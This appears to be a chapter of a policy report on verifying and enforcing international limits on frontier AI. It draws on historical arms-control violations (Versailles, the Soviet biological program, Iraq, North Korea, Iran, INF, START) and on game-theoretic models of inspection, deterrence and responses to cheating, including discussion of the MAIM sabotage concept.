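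## What past arms-control regimes caught and what they missed

No one has yet run a verification regime for AI, so the best evidence about how one would work under pressure comes from arms-control treaties, several of which governments have violated. The useful facts about each case are what the treaty banned, how the other parties checked compliance, who found the violation, how long that took, and what happened next.

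### When inspectors leave or never arrive

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. An Allied commission with several hundred officers began inspecting barracks and factories in 1920. It found many hidden weapons but could not inspect the Soviet Union, where the German army trained pilots, and later tank crews, at secret schools. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported on secret military cooperation between the two countries, and the politician Philipp Scheidemann denounced it in the German parliament. The Allies withdrew their inspectors in January 1927 despite these disclosures.

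In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would conscript soldiers. Three months later, Britain agreed that he could build a navy 35 percent as large as its own. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, blame a lack of political will. The other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but did nothing that would have stopped it.

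The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has never provided for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons program, partly under the cover of a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a leak, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and outsiders had no right to inspect the site. Outsiders learned the scale of the program only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992, but Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

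This case is the closest match for a ban on AI research. The forbidden work used ordinary laboratories and had a civilian explanation, and the best evidence came from people who had taken part in it.

### Nuclear inspectors in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

Iraq had promised under the NPT not to build nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year but checked only declared material in certain buildings of the Tuwaitha research center. In other buildings there, and at secret plants elsewhere, Iraq was working on enriching uranium for a bomb. One of its methods used huge electromagnets. The United States had abandoned this method after the Second World War, and few analysts were looking for it.

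After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash program, alongside its main nuclear weapons program, to make a bomb from reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting. It hoped to finish within months, about the time between inspections, but the Gulf War interrupted the work. Inspectors uncovered the main program in 1991 with help from a defector, after Iraq had lost the war and the Security Council had given them the right to go anywhere. They did not learn about the crash program until 1995.

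According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, governments greatly strengthened nuclear inspections because of this near miss. In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places where a state has not declared any nuclear material.

The agency did better in North Korea, which first let inspectors in during 1992. The government declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples showed that it had done so at least three times. American satellite images also showed two sites that seemed to hold waste from the undeclared work. The IAEA demanded access to them in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

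A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years under IAEA monitoring. The deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and left the NPT in January 2003. It tested a bomb in October 2006, 13 years after other governments learned that its declaration was false.

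South Africa shows what inspectors can do when a government cooperates. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the NPT in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the program in 1993. IAEA inspectors compared years of operating records from the enrichment plant with the remaining uranium and found no sign that any was missing, although South Africa had destroyed many of its weapons documents. They could visit almost any site and interview the people who had worked there. A new party to an AI treaty could offer similar access to prove that it had declared all its chips.

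### Treaties between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union at first relied on satellites to check each other's compliance with arms agreements. Their 1972 treaty on missile defenses allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help direct a nationwide defense. In 1983 American satellites spotted one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border. Soviet officials claimed it would track spacecraft. They let a group from the US Congress visit in 1987, admitted the violation in 1989, and then dismantled the radar, which had never gone into operation. The Americans had time to object because the building was enormous and took years to finish.

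The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, each while the other's inspectors watched. Each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15, and later 10. In addition, each could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. These inspection rights ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban had no end date.

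According to the US government, Russia began testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the 9M729, in 2008. Russia flew it more than 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and flew it shorter distances from a mobile launcher. American intelligence agencies concluded from the two sets of tests that Russia had a mobile missile with a forbidden range. The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014. Russia denied the charge and deployed the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

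Inspections of long-range missiles have a better record. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), in force from 1994 to 2009, let inspectors count the warheads on a missile while a cover hid their design. American teams carried out more than 600 inspections, and both sides met the final limits on time in 2001, though they argued about details.

The successor treaty, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The U.S. State Department counted 328 inspections under it. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and that Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time in over 50 years no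 agreement caps the two largest nuclear arsenals.

Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in February that Russia would informally keep to the limits of the expired New START treaty as long as the United States did, as reported in TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026). Nothing firmer had replaced the treaty by late November. Russia and its allies regretted that their proposal had failed, according to *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable and no plan for arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

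### Iran from the 2015 agreement to late 2026

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set an explicit goal for breakout time, which usually means the time a country needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The limits would have kept this at a year or more, for at least ten years, if Iran used its declared plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Making a working weapon would take longer. The IAEA reported in 2017 that its inspectors were spending 3,000 calendar days a year in Iran. IAEA and U.S. officials were confident that they could detect a breakout at declared or secret sites, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022).

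The United States left the agreement in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied with it. Iran then gradually abandoned the limits, and inspectors saw it happen. According to a summary by Legis1, inspectors first verified excesses in July 2019, and the agreement's extra monitoring ended in February 2021. The summary also reports an American intelligence estimate from May 2025 that Iran probably needed less than a week to produce enough uranium for one weapon. By that estimate, the breakout time had shrunk to less than a fiftieth of its original length, and other governments had been watching for most of that period.

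The IAEA investigated uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared. According to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), the investigation dated back to 2018, but the agency's board did not find Iran in non-compliance until 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Israel and the United States attacked again in February 2026.

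The IAEA board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times before voting to do so on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and each can veto any action by the council, so little was likely to follow, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. But a similar report in 2006 had led the council to impose several rounds of sanctions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

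By then the agency had lost track of Iran's uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent when the bombing began, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The agency did not even know the exact location of a new enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan. Commercial satellite images showed vehicles coming and going at a tunnel entrance there, but not what they were carrying.

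By 13 November, inspectors had still visited no facility since the summer except the Bushehr power plant, in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons, but this does not prove that Iran has built or is building a bomb.

Iran has ruled out regular monitoring for now. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes its argument that a country under threat of attack need not accept full inspection. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, which have twice followed IAEA findings. It also complains that a US offer of $20 million for information about its nuclear work could tempt inspectors to spy. Whether or not these complaints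 are sincere, other governments may now worry more about what inspectors could expose them to. Coe and Vaynman identified the same fear in Iraq.

### Patterns in the record

| Case | What the rules banned | Monitoring | Main source of discovery | Time to discovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1919–35 | Large army, tanks, air force, submarines | Allied inspectors until 1927 | Inspectors and the press | Months to several years | Inspectors left, and Germany rearmed openly |
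| Soviet biological program | Biological weapons | No routine inspections | Defector | About 17 years to learn its scale | Admission in 1992, military sites still closed |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | New early-warning radars away from the border | Satellites | Satellites | Before completion | Dismantled after a six-year dispute |
| Iraq before 1991 | Nuclear weapons work, undeclared material | Visits to declared buildings | Postwar inspectors and a defector | Nearly a decade | Inspectors dismantled the program after a war |
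| North Korea, 1992–2006 | Undeclared plutonium | IAEA inspectors | Inspectors' samples | Months after inspections began | Eight-year freeze, then a bomb |
| Iran, undeclared sites | Undeclared nuclear material | IAEA inspectors | Foreign intelligence and inspectors' samples | Probably more than a decade | Non-compliance finding in 2025, referral in 2026 |
| Iran, enrichment after 2019 | Enrichment beyond the 2015 limits | Close monitoring until 2021 | Inspectors | Very soon | Failed talks, war, lost access |
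| 9M729 missile | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | Satellites and other intelligence | American intelligence | About five years from first test to first complaint | Treaty ended in 2019 |
| START, 1994–2009 | Long-range weapons above agreed limits | Satellites and frequent inspections | No major violation known | – | Both sides met the limits |
| South Africa after 1991 | Nuclear weapons, undeclared material | Inspectors with very wide access | No violation known | – | IAEA confirmed the declared inventory |

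Undeclared sites were harder to find than violations at places inspectors could enter. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the IAEA's older system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. The paper finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind: nuclear safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the INF and START inspections, and the worldwide sensors that detect nuclear tests.

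Inspectors missed much of Iraq's program even though it was on a declared site, because it was in buildings they did not enter. An AI regime would make the same mistake if it monitored only the server halls that an owner chose to list. The Krasnoyarsk radar was detected even though no one had declared it, because it was too big to miss, as a new data center with 100,000 chips would be.

Outside intelligence often supplied the first lead. It was decisive in exposing the Soviet biological program, the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile, and it helped with Iran's undeclared sites. Inspectors with access to the facilities made the main discovery in North Korea and when Iran exceeded its enrichment limits. The IAEA relies on voluntary tips from intelligence agencies to find suspicious sites. An AI regime would need a way to receive and test such tips, since the agencies may be mistaken or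 have their own motives.

The cases also suggest that detection often fails to bring an effective response. Krasnoyarsk was the only violation in the table that a government reversed under diplomatic pressure alone. The response to North Korea gained eight years of delay, which was valuable but not enough. In Germany and Iran, officials had plenty of evidence while they could still act, but governments disagreed about what to do or were unwilling to accept the consequences of acting.

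Monitoring often ended before the limits did, a pattern that may matter more for durability. Allied inspectors left Germany eight years before it openly rejected the Versailles limits. INF inspections ended seven years before the first reported 9M729 test, and New START inspections stopped almost six years before that treaty expired. The reasons included an agreed end date, a pandemic and a diplomatic bargain, so a regime can lose its inspectors even if nobody sets out to cheat. The right to inspect AI data centers should last at least as long as the limits, and remote sensors should keep recording if inspectors have to leave.

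Iran shows why a gap in monitoring is hard to repair. The IAEA has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it cannot say how many centrifuges exist. A year-long gap in a chip register would leave the same uncertainty. Inspectors could count the chips they found afterward but could not rule out that someone had moved others to a secret site.

The delays in the table would be too long for verifying AI development. Even in North Korea, where inspectors worked quickly, about nine months passed between the first inspections and the formal demand to see the suspected sites. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish the 29-day training run discussed earlier nine times in that time. Continuous monitoring could work much faster at declared data centers, as frequent inspections did in Iran. But none of these cases suggests that investigators would reliably find and prove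 secret work within a month.

### Why no one has used a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on challenge inspections favor the country requesting one. The treaty organization's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Yet no country has requested one since the treaty came into force in 1997, even after doubts arose about whether Syria had declared its whole stockpile and after Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. Governments have instead used fact-finding missions, technical assistance and other less confrontational procedures.

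Governments have good reasons to hesitate before requesting a challenge inspection. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned about a site. If the host has already cleaned up, inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish, and the host can claim innocence despite having cheated. The accused country may also demand an inspection in return. The threat of a challenge may still have deterred some violations, but no one can tell how many, and the right to request an inspection becomes harder to invoke if governments never use it.

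The INF Treaty gave each side a yearly quota of short-notice inspections, so neither government had to accuse the other to get one, and the visits became routine. But the quotas covered only listed sites. An AI treaty could let each side use some of its quota to inspect any building that draws more than a certain amount of power, without giving a reason. The MIRI draft's 20 challenge inspections a year would be more useful if they worked this way.

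### Do stricter rules work better?

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), at Uppsala University's center for nuclear disarmament, tried to measure how strict arms-control agreements are. In *Trust but Quantify*, they scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features: the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access, the inspectors' independence from the parties, whether inspections happen automatically, provisions for monitoring by satellites and other national means, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover.

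START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84, the INF Treaty at 53.74 and the Iran agreement at 48.82. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, which Wan and colleagues explain mainly by politics. The United States and the Soviet Union could demand strict checks because their incentives and abilities were similar, whereas agreements among many countries tended to have weaker checks even for equally dangerous weapons. That supports starting an AI regime with two or three leading powers, although the countries left out could still cause trouble.

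The scores come from a two-day research event, and the group chose the weights itself. The scores measure what an agreement provides for, so a treaty gets the same score whether or not anyone carries out the inspections. New START still scores well, although inspectors made no visits in its last five years.

The scores also show no sign that strict verification makes agreements last. All four of the highest-scoring agreements have ended, while the Biological Weapons Convention and the low-scoring Antarctic and Seabed treaties remain in force. This is partly because START I and New START had expiry dates, and few governments wanted to put nuclear weapons on the seabed. But if an AI treaty restricted something governments badly wanted, strong inspections would not be enough to preserve it.

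### What the record leaves out

Two selection problems make this history a poor guide to how often governments cheat. The first is that it includes only the violations someone discovered. Suppose historians know of eight violations of some group of treaties. If they eventually learn about 80 percent of violations, there were about ten in all, but if they learn about only 20 percent, there were about 40. Historians can't tell which from the eight cases alone. A system with no known failures may therefore have caught every serious violation, or it may have missed some that no one else has found.

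Many of the best-documented secret weapons programs came to light because a government lost a war, collapsed or changed direction, as in Iraq, the Soviet Union and South Africa. Governments that have stayed in power and kept their archives closed may have similar secrets. Recent cheating is especially likely to be missing from the record. If it takes as long to discover as the Soviet biological program did, cheating that began after 2009 could still be secret in late 2026.

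The record of past treaties is also biased, because governments prefer to sign treaties that the other side has little reason to break. Imagine 100 possible agreements, half with a 5 percent chance of serious cheating and half with a 50 percent chance. If governments sign only the safer half, they will see serious cheating in 5 percent of agreements, compared with 27.5 percent if they had signed all 100. A cap on frontier AI might belong in the riskier half, because the first country to break it could gain far more than the Soviet Union would have gained from a few extra missiles.

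Accounts of nuclear inspections are biased toward Iraq, North Korea and Iran because those countries caused crises. Almost none of the countries that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons have built any, and their routine inspections attract little attention.

### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg think the historical record rules out an AI agreement with China. Their article, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute skeptical of arms control, cites China's conduct under trade agreements and compares the country to Germany under Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. They think China would want an agreement because it would cheat while courts and laws forced American companies to obey, and because it is behind in building models and chips and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They conclude that the United States should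 deny China advanced chips and develop AI as fast as possible.

The Soviet biological program is the strongest evidence in the record that a treaty relying on each side to police itself would be a bad deal for the more open country. The secretive Soviet government signed a ban on biological weapons, built a huge program in violation of it, and hid the program's scale for 17 years. An American or British program of that size would probably have had more trouble with journalists, legislators and courts.

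The comparison with Germany helps Dodge and Hochberg's case less. Germany carried out much of its secret rearmament in the 1920s, when it was a parliamentary democracy, so elections and courts do not guarantee compliance. They also say that the other powers knew about the violations. If so, the Treaty of Versailles failed because governments would not enforce it, and its failure does not show that inspection is impossible.

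Soviet compliance also varied with how it was checked. The Soviet Union cheated massively on a ban that had no inspections, had to give up a radar that satellites had found, and destroyed 1,846 missiles in front of American inspectors. This record counts against the idea that a particular government will cheat on any agreement it signs. It doesn't prove that inspections caused the better behavior, because the Soviet government was also becoming more open in the late 1980s.

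Dodge and Hochberg cite no Chinese violation of an arms-control treaty. Trade disputes are weak evidence of how China would treat one, since they usually involve rules that both sides interpret differently, and breaking those rules is not comparable to starting a weapons program. The U.S. State Department has questioned China's compliance with the ban on biological weapons and its activities at a nuclear test site, and China rejects those complaints. China has never accepted inspections like those under START, so there is little direct evidence about how it would behave under them.

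Dodge and Hochberg also argue that inspectors cannot verify limits on AI because the same model can write a legal brief and plan a cyberattack. A limit on the size of training runs avoids part of this problem because it does not depend on what the model is for. Their own policy requires tracking chips, including those already sold. If the United States could do that well enough to keep chips out of China without China's help, a treaty that required both countries to open their records should make tracking easier.

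An AI agreement should not depend on China's goodwill or America's. The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement openly rather than violating it in secret, but Iran still did not get the benefits it had expected.

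## Making commitments enforceable after a violation is found

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Diplomats were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, and Iklé thought they were neglecting what would happen after detection. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, quotes his warning that inspection will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) had examined how likely a cheat was to ignore the risk of detection unless it expected the consequences to outweigh the gains. Plans for AI agreements often have the same gap. Koopmanschap and Barten say that their own analysis does not specify how to respond once inspectors detect a violation.

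Countries may not respond even when cheating is proven. Iklé expected the injured country to be reluctant to endanger other plans it had for its relations with the cheat. He also had little faith in world opinion, because people soon forget. Roberts adds that most parties to a large treaty may not feel threatened by a particular violation. Middle Eastern members of the NPT took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members in Iraq's.

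Other governments may also doubt the evidence. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to persuade many friendly governments. Roberts suspects that some governments would rather argue about evidence than join in punishing anyone. The sealed computer room described earlier might help, because the accused country's own computers would have to confirm the result. But that country could block an unwelcome result by making its computers report a different one, so the parties would need to treat repeated mismatches as grounds for a response.

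### When inspection deters cheating

Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned work on *inspection games*. In these models, one player decides whether to break a rule and the other tries to detect violations. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. Suppose a ticket costs €3 and the fine for not having one is €60. If inspectors check one passenger in 20, a fare-dodger pays an average of €3 per trip in fines and so gains nothing by dodging.

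For a treaty, set the value of compliance at zero. A state gains G if its cheating goes undetected and loses L if others catch it in time. If the probability of timely detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. That is less than zero, and inspection deters cheating, when:

p > G/(G + L)

If a state would gain as much from an undetected violation as it would lose by being caught, the chance of detection has to be above 50 percent to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to be above 90 percent. Munich's public transport can rely on occasional ticket checks because the fine is much larger than the fare, but nobody can fine a great power 20 times what it hopes to gain from superintelligence.

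Detection is timely only if the other parties respond before the breakout time runs out. Suppose inspectors have a 95 percent chance of detecting a violation in time, but the other parties then have only a 50 percent chance of agreeing on an effective response. Then p is about 48 percent, which is too low to deter cheating even when G equals L.

A sensible cheat also chooses the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats a regime's chance of detection as roughly that of its weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites but only 40 percent at hidden ones, p is about 40 percent, and inspection deters cheating only if G is less than two-thirds of L. Inspections can still help by reducing G. For example, a cheat that has to use small, scattered sites gains less than one that can use a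 large data center. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a 1989 report, includes this reduction in G in its framework.

False alarms raise the required p. If an honest state has probability *a* of being falsely accused and would lose F as a result, the condition becomes p > (G + aF)/(G + L). With G and L both at 10, F at 5 and *a* at 20 percent, the required p rises from 50 to 55 percent.

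Inspectors also have a reason to relax when everyone seems to be complying, since checks can then produce only false alarms, but doing so makes cheating worthwhile again. In Avenhaus's model, an inspector can escape this cycle by credibly announcing its inspection policy in advance and sticking to it, which *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995) calls leadership. An AI regime could do the same by publishing how often it will sample records, without revealing which ones.

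It may be difficult to make L, the violator's loss if caught, large. Iklé distinguished restorative measures, which return the military balance to what it would have been without the treaty, from punitive measures, which go further. He described a cheat's view of restorative measures as "heads you lose, tails we're even". With only restorative measures, L is about zero for a cheat that never valued the treaty, so no realistic level of detection will deter it. Punitive measures deter better, but the injured country must spend more on defense and risk a more intense arms race.

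The condition becomes almost impossible to meet if governments think that the first country to build advanced AI will win permanently. An essay in Lawfare that criticizes the AI race describes participants who think that the winner will "rule the world" and that second place could mean annihilation. If a government values winning 99 times as much as what it would lose by getting caught, p has to be above 99 percent. A permanent winner also could not be punished, so the other parties would have only one chance to respond. Fear of permanent defeat would strengthen the motive for secret programs that worried the consultants of 1946.

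### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

That pessimistic conclusion depends on racing alone being attractive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that it would be a terrible choice. The paper assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Rivals would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat the world's armies would also put anyone who lost control of it in mortal danger, and whoever kept control could use it to overthrow their own country's government.

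In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Katzke and Futerman think that governments are instead in a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself and races only if it expects the other to race. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table gives the 2 to the country that held back if read in the usual order, but that would not be a trust dilemma.)

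Let q be the chance that the rival will hold back. The average payoff is 10q for holding back and 2q + (1 − q) for racing. Holding back is better when q is above 1/9, so a country needs only modest confidence that its rival will do the same.

Changing the payoff for racing while the other country complies changes the game. The table keeps the other payoffs the same and assumes that a country caught in time ends up in a mutual race. That country then gets 9 less than it would have by complying, so L is 9. Only the payoff of 2 comes from Katzke and Futerman.

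| Belief about racing alone | Payoff for racing alone | Game | Timely detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would probably end in war or loss of control | 2 | Trust dilemma | None, if each side trusts the other to hold back |
| It would bring a modest advantage | 12 | Prisoner's dilemma | Above 18 percent |
| It would bring a large advantage | 19 | Prisoner's dilemma | Above 50 percent |
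| It would bring lasting dominance | 91 | Prisoner's dilemma | Above 90 percent |

Inspection has to make cheating too risky in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma it only has to reassure honest parties. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. A government that cared only about survival would go ahead. Even inspections that were far from perfect would change its mind if they lowered its estimate of the chance that China will build superintelligence below 10 percent.

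Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement would need little enforcement, because shared fear of the consequences might be enough. This is probably too optimistic. Governments may disagree about the danger, and one that expects to keep control of its AI may be in a prisoner's dilemma while its rival is in a trust dilemma. A safety breakthrough could have the same effect by making racing alone look survivable. A ruler who expects to control the system personally may also welcome the concentration of power that they count as a danger. Governments can't see one another's beliefs, so an agreement should be able to deter a government that finds racing attractive.

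### Promises between rivals whose power is changing

Governments that want to keep an agreement today may not want to later. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, explains how this *commitment problem* can cause wars. A rising country may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is stronger. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

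For example, suppose two countries share something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning it all in a war that would cost each of them 15, so fighting is worth 35 to each and both prefer an equal split. Now suppose that in five years one country will have an 80 percent chance of winning. Fighting would then be worth only 5 to the weaker country, so the stronger one would need to offer it only slightly more than that. If the weaker country expects this, it may choose to fight now, while fighting is still worth 35.

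During an AI pause, the time available to respond to a violation can shrink even if neither country's AI improves. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind that both stop developing more capable AI while their computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed after two years, it would need less than six, leaving the leader much less time to respond. In this example, after about 19 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a pause should also limit the growth of each side's computing capacity.

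The problem remains even when both sides have equal computing capacity. A follower that matched the leader's capacity would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Both sides racing also remains a stable outcome in Gan's model, so a good agreement could still collapse if each side came to expect the other to leave.

### Responses from inspection to sabotage

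NIPP (2021), the institute that published Dodge and Hochberg's article, lists questions about past violations that include responses ranging from inaction to military action. An AI agreement could use five responses of increasing severity.

| Response | Who can block it | How fast it works | How it could escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inspection | The suspected state, by refusing entry | Days, if the rules already allow it | The host expels all inspectors as spies |
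| Suspended chip supply or market access | Supplier countries, or a council where the violator has a veto | Days to impose, months or years to limit computing | Trade retaliation, or a blockade |
| Matching resumption of work | Nobody outside the responding country | Weeks, if chips and staff are ready | A full race |
| Jointly controlled shutdown | The violator, if its consent is necessary | Seconds to weeks | The target treats it as an attack |
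| Sabotage | Nobody legally, but good security may defeat it | Hours if prepared, otherwise months | Counterattacks and possibly war |

More inspection is the natural first step because the evidence may be mistaken. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests inspectors who work alongside a company's staff, question them and examine the equipment by hand. But a party that is cheating can use an inquiry to gain time. The agreement should set a deadline after which refusing access counts as a violation, so that nobody has to prove what is inside the building.

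Trade penalties may do more to deter cheating than to stop it once it has begun, because a country halfway through a forbidden training run already has its chips. Iklé expected sanctions to work better against cautious cheats than bold ones and to be hard to maintain. Still, Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, believed sanctions had played an important part in influencing its leaders.

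Automatic penalties reduce the risk of delay or a veto. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a participant could report a serious breach, and United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote, and Iran's supporters could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China rejected the result, which shows that governments may not all apply a penalty even when it is legally automatic.

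If one government breaks the agreement, another can resume its own development without anyone's permission. Gan finds that a government will do this after a timely discovery if recovering its position is worth the added cost and risk, and assumes that it is. The threat is less believable from a government that thinks superintelligence would kill everyone. Such a government could more believably threaten to resume work only up to the level the cheater has reached. It would also need to keep chips and trained staff in reserve. Dismantling chips gives everyone more warning of a breakout but slows this response.

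A jointly controlled shutdown would stop the work directly, but if both sides have to approve it, the violator can refuse. It is safer to let chips run only while they hold a license that both sides keep renewing, because either side can then stop the other's declared chips by withholding renewal. If licenses last 30 days, a violator could start a 29-day run just after renewal and finish it. With weekly licenses, the run would be at most about a quarter complete when the license expired. But a government could also use this power during an unrelated dispute to switch off chips that its rival's hospitals and banks depend on, so shutdown rights should cover only large training clusters. These rights would not affect chips hidden elsewhere.

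The last resort is to sabotage the violator's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how the threat of sabotage could prevent an AI race. Under *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), any state that tries to gain dominance through AI expects its rivals to disable the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centers. They compare MAIM to nuclear deterrence and say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks.

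MAIM does not need a treaty, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that states do need clear red lines, ways to monitor them, and the ability and will to carry out the threat. Security at AI projects also has to be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival governments to get in. That balance looks hard to maintain, since every government has reasons to protect its own project. A large training run might be fairly easy to sabotage, but saboteurs would first have to find it if it were hidden, and sabotage cannot undo the theft of a finished model.

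*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and some may not have understood the threat. Progress in chips and methods would probably also make the deterrence temporary. But it points out that an unrestrained race raises the risk of escalation too, and that deterrence could buy time for safety research.

An attacker may also misjudge how far a conflict will go. Katzke and Futerman argue that the option of a non-nuclear attack, such as a cyberattack or conventional strike, might make a preemptive strike more likely because it could seem less likely to provoke full retaliation. In a mutual verification regime, the threat of sabotage would also make inspections riskier, since an attacker could use inspection reports to choose targets. Iran's complaints about its inspectors show how quickly that fear can lead a state to close its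 sites to them.

### States that never join

A country outside the agreement isn't bound by it, and could build dangerous AI or rent its data centers to a member that wants to cheat. Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles in a similar way in the 1920s by training military pilots in the Soviet Union. Members should therefore be responsible for the computing power that their governments and companies own or rent anywhere in the world.

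Members can also penalize countries for staying out. Roberts notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention bans selling non-members certain chemicals that are used in both industry and weapons. An AI agreement could do the same for advanced chips, the machines that make them, and access to large data centers. This would work well against most countries because so few companies make these products. It would not work against a country that could supply itself, so an agreement that left out the United States or China would have little chance of success.

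A supply ban does not remove chips that a country already has. An outsider with 10,000 H100s would still need less than a year to finish the run of 10^26 operations discussed earlier. Members could offer it trade and access to existing AI in return for inspections, but they would also have to decide what to do if it refused. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Katzke and Futerman think the fear of conflict may make such force unnecessary. Their argument is less convincing for an outsider that does not believe AI is dangerous, or that has nuclear weapons and expects nobody to attack it.

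Members might respond to outsiders more readily than countries responded to past nuclear violations. If members believe that a superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone, they cannot treat it as another region's problem. But if only the leading powers believe this, other countries may see the arrangement as a cartel to keep them behind.

### Commitments built into chips

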